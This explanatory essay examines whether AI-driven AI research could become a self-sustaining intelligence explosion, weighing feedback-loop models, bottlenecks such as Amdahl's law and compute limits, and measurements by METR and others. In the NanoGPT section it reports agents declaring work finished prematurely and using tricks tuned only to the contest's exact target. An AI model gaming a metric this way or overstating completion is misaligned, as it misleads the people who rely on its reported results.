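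Under the formula, whether failures must be fully solved depends on how a compares with σ. If a is twice σ, the loop amplifies improvements as long as more than half of the potential gain survives, so patches could be enough. If a is only slightly greater than σ, almost all of the gain must survive. If a is less than σ, even perfectly reliable AI could not sustain the loop. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case applies, and Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations of the model, not forecasts.

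A failure's effect on the feedback loop also depends on how the failure changes as models improve. Suppose AI does all the research and half of every model's work is useless. A model that does twice as much work still does twice as much useful work, so the flaw halves the pace of research but doesn't change the strength of the loop. If people still did much of the research, the same flaw would weaken the loop, because AI would contribute a smaller share of the useful work.

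A failure that gets rarer with each model strengthens the loop. Cutting the useless share of a model's output from 50% to 45% raises useful output by 10%, even if the model is no better in any other way. The loop weakens when a fixed number of human reviewers must check for a failure. As AI produces more work, the reviewers can check only a shrinking share of it, so each better model adds less than the one before.

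In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or more chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress. An industry can also cross the threshold before any company in it does so alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each one's improvements add 0.4 through the other's research, the number for the pair is 1.1.

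Each pass through the feedback loop takes time, however strong the loop is. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it could grow by at most 50% per cycle. Ord likewise shows that capability cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without capability ever becoming infinite.

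Eth and Davidson think training could become faster. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Training each generation faster would mean giving up some of the capability it could have had.

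### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop depends only on the skills that help improve AI algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability. They contrast this with broad capability, which is skill across the range of work in the wider economy. The condition could therefore hold, and algorithms could improve faster and faster, while most of the economy changed little.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term. Many of the skills involved produce results that computers can check, and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. AI might surpass people at such tasks without surpassing them in practical fields, where good training data may be scarce.

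For broad capability to accelerate as well, better algorithms have to keep making AI better at ordinary work. Suppose each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up the growth of efficiency by 0.2%. If each 1% rise also always increases broad capability by the same percentage, broad capability accelerates too. But if this effect on capability weakens by 0.5% with each 1% rise in efficiency, the growth of broad capability slows by about 0.3% each time, even though algorithms are improving faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in the effect per 1% rise in efficiency a "superelasticity". With the 0.2% speed-up assumed here, broad capability accelerates only if the superelasticity is above −0.2.

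Their best guess is that the superelasticity for AI capability overall is close to zero. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Over a very wide range, each tenfold increase in training compute has added about the same number of ECI points. But benchmarks mostly test tasks that are easy to score, so a steady rise in the index does not show that AI is improving as steadily at other work in the economy. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. Slow adoption could also explain this result, so it is only weak evidence about what AI can do.

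Dividing capabilities into narrow and broad is a simplification. Progress in narrow skills would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, which are useful outside AI companies. A system working only to improve benchmark scores might also discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, and broad capability could then catch up quickly. Or AI might be very good at making concrete improvements to algorithms but remain poor at the major breakthroughs that would give models better judgment. Narrow progress might then lead mostly to more narrow progress.

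### The estimate: 15% needed, about 9% observed

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition. Algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, according to a 2024 study, and they assume research effort was too, since both staff and computing power were growing at about that rate. These rates give a return to research of 1.

The capability response is estimated from how ECI scores rise with training computing power. A 1% increase in computing power is associated with a rise of about 0.065 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount. They define capability so that each hundredth of a point counts as a 1% rise, which makes the capability response 6.5. A different scale would change the capability response and the effort response in opposite directions, so their product would stay the same.

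With these values, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. Equivalently, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and those points have to double research effort.

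To see whether AI has been doing this well, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey published in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

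With these figures, the product in the condition is about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. And Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

### How uncertain the numbers are

The 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit of AI probably grew. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company was finding AI far more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. So the loop could have recently become strong enough even though the average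 is below the threshold.

A different estimate of the return to research could also change the threshold a lot. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover everything developers do to improve a model. One estimate from 2026 is tenfold growth a year. If research effort was still only tripling, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. Another study found that efficiency at the largest scales grew only 2.5-fold a year, which would put the threshold at about 18%.

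Research effort is hard to measure too. The hundredfold rise in AI coding at OpenAI implies that effort has recently grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would mean the return to research is lower than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues could not correct for this because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending.

They consider the capability response the best-measured of the three, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms are as good as more computing power. One study they cite found that recent algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. A company with a fixed supply of chips would gain little from finding improvements that work only with more computing power than it has. AI researchers might look instead for improvements that work at the scale they have, which human researchers had less reason to do while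 their computing power kept growing.

The effort response is the weakest part of the estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. They also offer a second way to estimate it, based on earlier research suggesting that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, AI's share of the budget should roughly match its share of the effect on research. If half of the budget went on running AI researchers, one more point would raise research effort by about 7.5% to 15%, and only the top of that range reaches the threshold.

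The same method shows why full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If running AI researchers took up the entire budget, the product in the condition would be between about 1 and 2. If experiments still took up half of it, the product would be between 0.5 and 1, even with no people involved. These results are very rough because the figures behind the 15% to 30% are old and come from two studies that used different tasks and models.

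In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but they find none overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with nearly any other technology, but sees no sign in the data of a sudden explosion. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

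Naam refers to the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, so the two results are easy to compare. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a product of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. If the return to research is 1 and the capability response is 6.5, this implies that each ECI point raises research effort by only about 1.5% to 3%, instead of 9%. Several assumptions would lower the figure that far.

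| Assumed effect of AI over the 16 points | Rise in research effort per point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort rises fourfold | 9% | 1.8 |
| Research effort doubles | 4% | 3.6 |
| Human researchers' output rises fourfold, but their work is a third of research costs | 3% | 5.3 |
| Research effort rises 1.4-fold | 2% | 7.3 |
| Human researchers' output doubles, and their work is a third of research costs | 1.5% | 11 |

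Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, but technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and few of the workers METR surveyed may have been doing AI research.

The other difference is whether a gain in people's output raises total research effort by as much. AI companies also spend heavily on computing power for experiments, and faster engineers do not supply more of it. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If so, making researchers four times as productive would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues mention this problem, but they calculate their 9% as if the fourfold gain applied to the whole research effort. Correcting for this is enough to bring the result into Naam's range, even if the engineers' own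 estimate is right.

The method based on budget shares gives the same range if AI researchers account for about a tenth of research spending. One more ECI point would then raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong. If their share grew to half and the other numbers stayed the same, the loop would become five times as strong. A loop that is weak today could therefore become much stronger if companies find it worthwhile to give AI far more of the research.

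## What happens when some research tasks cannot be automated

As long as AI chooses experiments badly, people have to choose them, and thousands of coding agents may have to wait for a few people to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks that limit the whole process however abundant everything else becomes.

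### Amdahl's law

The simplest bottleneck formula comes from computer architecture, where engineers use it to work out how much faster a program can run if they can speed up only part of it. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten months, five for coding and five for deciding what to code and making sense of the results. If coding became instant, the project would still take five months, so research would run at most twice as fast. If coding had taken nine of the ten months, the project would take one month, and research would run ten times as fast.

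| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last few tasks matter more as AI gets faster at the others. When AI is ten times as fast as people, extending it from 90% of the work to 99% doesn't quite double the overall speed of research. When AI is infinitely fast, the same step multiplies that speed by ten. So a failure that slows research only slightly today could become the main limit on progress later, even if it gets no worse.

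A patch can raise the limit without removing it. If people still had to make every decision, but AI's suggestions let them decide twice as fast, the ten-month project would take two and a half months instead of five.

### When one input can replace another

Researchers can change the mix of work in a project, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix. A team that can write code with almost no effort may try five versions of an idea instead of spending a week arguing about which one to try.

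Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For two equally important inputs, such as computing power K and intellectual labour L, a standard formula is

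research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour becomes unlimited. If both inputs start at 1 and computing power stays there, research effort can then rise to at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible rise in research effort |
|---|---|
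| 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or above | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 therefore means that a limit exists, but not that the limit is low. Getting near the limit can also take a very large amount of labour. At an elasticity of 0.8, multiplying labour by 100 raises research effort only about fivefold, and raising research effort eightfold takes almost 800 times as much labour.

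In AI research, the elasticity depends largely on how much good thinking can reduce the need for experiments. Good researchers design experiments carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them, and use small trials to predict what will happen at full scale. If AI could do this very well, it could make much faster progress on the same chips. But if most ideas need a large trial to show whether they work, extra thinking soon stops helping. An AI system with poor research judgment would presumably need more experiments, so the elasticity may depend on which failures remain.

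*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other. This method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, far above the level at which computing power would hold back an explosion.

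But experiments also grew as models did, so a given amount of computing power allowed fewer experiments near the size of the best models. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion on a fixed supply of chips would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could cause one without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

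The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the companies did not publish how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Even the first method gave 0.89, just below the critical value, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

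Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Epoch AI expected computing power to become a bottleneck, partly because inputs in other parts of the economy often depend on each other. Epoch argued, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that a software-driven acceleration would then last only until computing power ran short, though it knew of no good estimate of how soon that would be.

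### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of a training method. Cunningham and colleagues describe a method with two necessary parts whose costs add up, where AI can improve only the second. If each part costs $50 million per training run and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to $50.5 million. A 1% improvement in the second part raises overall efficiency by about 0.5% at the start, but by only about 0.09% after the first tenfold gain.

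Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". The feedback loop can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stop meeting it as the part that AI can't improve grows to make up most of the cost. A spurt can also end at a natural limit. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve achieved a large local gain that had a small overall effect. It made an important piece of the code for training Gemini models 23% faster, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), but Whitfill and Wu put the resulting reduction in training time at 1%. These figures imply that the code accounted for about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only about that much.

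Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller gains in the basic design of models, where checking takes more. A stall need not be permanent, since a better model may be able to improve the part that its predecessor could not. An explosion could then come as several spurts in quick succession, or the loop could stall for a long time before a model is capable of the next spurt.

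### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while a robot picks faster and more cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

apples remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where h and a are the amounts of human and robot searching, each adjusted for how quickly it finds apples. For example, suppose the robot can reach 60% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. Starting from a full tree, people and robots working separately might make this much progress:

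| Money spent | Apples picked by people | Apples picked by robots |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 38% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 60% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 60% |

The robots are far ahead at first, but people overtake them at a little over $9,000. Buying more robots would not help, because they would all search the same lower branches. The cheapest plan here is to spend about $2,600 on robots and everything after that on people. The robots save a lot of money at the start but don't make people faster at picking what is left.

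A taller robot, representing a better AI model, would reach new apples and produce another jump. If new models came often, the jumps could look like smooth progress. In Cunningham and Shetty's model of self-improvement, each harvest also helps build the next robot, so progress sustains itself if enough apples hang just above the current robot's reach. Continued progress therefore depends less on whether AI can reach the top of the tree today than on whether the easy improvements make it capable of slightly harder ones.

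In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty described most of AI's contributions as shallow. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, together cutting the training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty also quote mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been very good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" from a long list of unsolved ones. By that November, according to Understanding AI, Claude had found its proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge's guidance, and Lean's community had certified it as correct. The range of problems AI can solve can evidently grow quickly, at least in a field where computers can check the results.

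### Diminishing returns on NanoGPT

METR (2026) compared the returns on AI and human effort in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes between May 2024 and April 2026. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human labour, worth roughly $2,500. This cost hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

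METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of computing power, to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were due to random variation and vanished when METR ran their programs again. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's rate for human labour, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

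METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the spending level at which people overtake the agent for the same money. It was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Unlike the robots in the apple model, the newer models did not reach a limit. Each doubling of their spending added a roughly similar gain, so each further gain cost more than the last.

The agents' own failures explain some of this. They often declared the job finished before trying very hard, so METR's software had to prompt them to continue. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of a few settings. Both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also used tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas worth keeping, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs". He called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a way to load data faster,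 the "coolest one" of the batch.

The agents also used computing power very differently from people. One human contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agents' runs, though METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less.

The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost of an improvement. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out the earlier research that contributors drew on. The starting record also included some improvements by AI, so other agents had already found some of the easier ones. And METR tested agents working alone, while people working with AI may do better than either people or agents alone. Cunningham and colleagues still take the result as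 a sign that companies can't yet speed up this kind of research much just by running more agents.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI sped up only their coding.

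Amdahl's law rules out the eightfold rise in code if every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even infinitely fast coding could then at most double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. Either researchers found worthwhile uses for more code per project, or much of the extra code was worth little.

Kwa starts from the first explanation. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, researcher uplift is the rise in code raised to the power of the share of time spent on coding. That gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other elasticities give nearly the same answer:

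| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The answer barely changes because researchers can shift their time. If extra code is of little use without other work, they spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires them to be extremely fast at it. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. Kwa thinks a 23-fold gain is unrealistically high and concludes that the elasticity between coding and the rest of a researcher's job is at least 0.5. This estimate does not show whether thinking can replace computing power.

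AI probably helps more with unimportant code than with important code. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

One objection to Kwa's estimate of the uplift is that AI writes longer programs to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code became 1.83 times as long, the estimate would fall to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. For example, people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. If AI's code were 1.5 times as long as it needed to be, and half of what remained were useless, the real increase in code would be 2.7-fold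 and the uplift about 1.6.

Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. They may instead spend too much of it coding with AI, because it can be fun and because they may overestimate how much it helps. Developers in the METR trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa's result depends even more on the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI than on the elasticity. If that share was only a third, eight times as much code would imply an uplift of 2.0, even if every line were useful.

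Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because that pace also depends on computing power. By one formula he cites, a 2.8-fold researcher uplift would raise the overall pace only about 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold uplift. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the researcher uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

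### Lambert's brakes

AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks bottlenecks like these will prevent an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI is already improving AI, but in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

His first reason is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but a useful model must do well on many measures at once, and improving one often worsens another. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he says his team found that a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He considers this a lucky find that an agent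 could not have reached by steadily improving a score.

Lambert also expects little benefit from adding ever more agents. He uses Amdahl's law to argue that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and some people gain from 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of useful work for 300 or 400 every day. AI managers could in principle find work for the agents instead, but he expects them to run into the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, just as GPT-5 failed the same third of METR's tasks on every attempt.

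His last reason is that people will continue to decide who gets money and computing power. A company might let agents spend a million dollars a day on small improvements, but he doubts it would let them use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision.

Lambert's 2025 article criticised *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of a rapid intelligence explosion. A reader who thinks such an explosion is likely replied that the forecast already allows for messy research. It assumes that AI automates the engineering first and makes research about five times as fast. Without AI's help, people would need about five years to get from there to AI that can do all the research, so at five times the speed it takes one year. The reader expected only a threefold speed-up, which would make it 20 months. If the engineering gains were only 1.5-fold and the remaining research would take people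 15 years, the same calculation would give ten years. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much AI would speed up research and how much research would remain, and nobody has measured either well.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that by September 2026 he had come to appreciate how large a short-term acceleration companies could get by running thousands of agents on measurable problems. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times as fast in the near future, but he doesn't expect the same of forming hypotheses or building intuition. Under Amdahl's law, if designing and testing experiments takes up half of research time and the rest doesn't speed up, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. If it takes up 80%, research becomes 3.6 times as fast. He says that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would make him expect something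 less predictable.

### If the human share keeps shrinking

In all these calculations, the set of tasks that AI can't do stays fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Amdahl's law limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If people still do half the work, research can run at most twice as fast, however fast AI does the rest. If they do a quarter, the limit is four times, and if they do an eighth, it is eight times. If their share halved every year, the limit would double every year, so the human work would always be a bottleneck but would never stop the acceleration. If each halving took less time than the one before, the limit could rise faster than exponentially.

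Similarly, in the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage, so that share can get arbitrarily close to zero. This assumption rules out tasks that AI never learns to do. Lambert expects some to remain, writing that "a form of long tail will always exist".

If some research tasks always needed people, they would limit the speed of research, but the limit could be very high. If people's share of the work stopped shrinking at 5%, research could still run up to 20 times as fast, enough to fit a year's work into less than three weeks. With such a limit, capability could not become infinite in finite time, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find, but people living through it might well call it an intelligence explosion. If the share stopped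 at 40%, research could run at most two and a half times as fast, and Lambert's description would fit much better.

Davidson and colleagues model research in several sectors of the economy, where advances in one make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years after AI took over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it can't show whether an explosion could begin while AI still failed at some of that research. Their more general finding about bottlenecks is more relevant, but it depends on the speed of future automation, which a growth model can't determine.

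A shortage of computing power could also limit progress, even if the human share of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments stops the acceleration, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on this mixed. Davidson and colleagues' second feedback loop could help, since a growing economy can buy more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than the software loop. Opponents can also obstruct them. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

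## How much AI research has sped up so far

If chips or human judgment already limited AI research severely, heavy use of AI would hardly change its pace. The most direct way to check whether AI has sped up the work is to compare how long people take to do similar tasks with and without it. METR has tried this twice, but the second attempt gave unreliable results, largely because many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

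### The trial that stopped working

Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers gave METR lists of tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

In August 2025, METR began a larger study with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals range from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

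METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Holding back tasks like these can greatly reduce the measured saving. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't speed up the rest, it saves 40% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

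Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer either always uses AI or never does. The second design would give developers no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those keenest to use AI would be even less willing to join. An AI company running such a trial would have to take AI away from researchers it wants to work quickly. The trial would measure how much time AI saves on tasks, but not whether the extra work leads to better models.

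### Three agent workdays for every human one

AI companies can more easily count how much their researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research teams were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, which describes an account OpenAI published in September.

An agent workday is eight hours of running time. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the measure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. An agent that takes eight hours to do a job adds twice as much to the total as one that does the same job in four. Eight hours spent on a program that nobody uses also count in full. If OpenAI made its agents faster, the figure could fall while research sped up.

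The researchers are still working too, so if agents were as useful as people, 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday would bring total labour to 4.1 times what it was before. If an agent workday were worth only a tenth of a human one, the total would be about 1.3 times. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays fixed, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Research would then be about 2 times as fast if agents were as useful as people, and about 1.1 times as fast if they were a tenth as useful.

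An agent workday could also be worth more than a human one, since agents write code very quickly. We can't tell from the number of hours whether it is worth more or less. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI said complex tasks still needed human oversight, and that in a later count its agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

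A third approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve, which reflects everything that helps or hinders its research. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also had access to the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

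METR's main published measurement compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

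By the central estimate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR also judged overall that the rate of progress had about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower estimate across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so part of its apparent acceleration would not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

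The result also depends on including models that Anthropic had not released. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could instead fit a single jump in capability, with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at the old rate. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

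METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that share applies to the whole 1.9-fold estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For the all-developer estimate, the same share would give about 1.3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

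Some of the evidence may exist but remain secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help test Lambert's prediction that friction will keep progress close to linear. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind this finding. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

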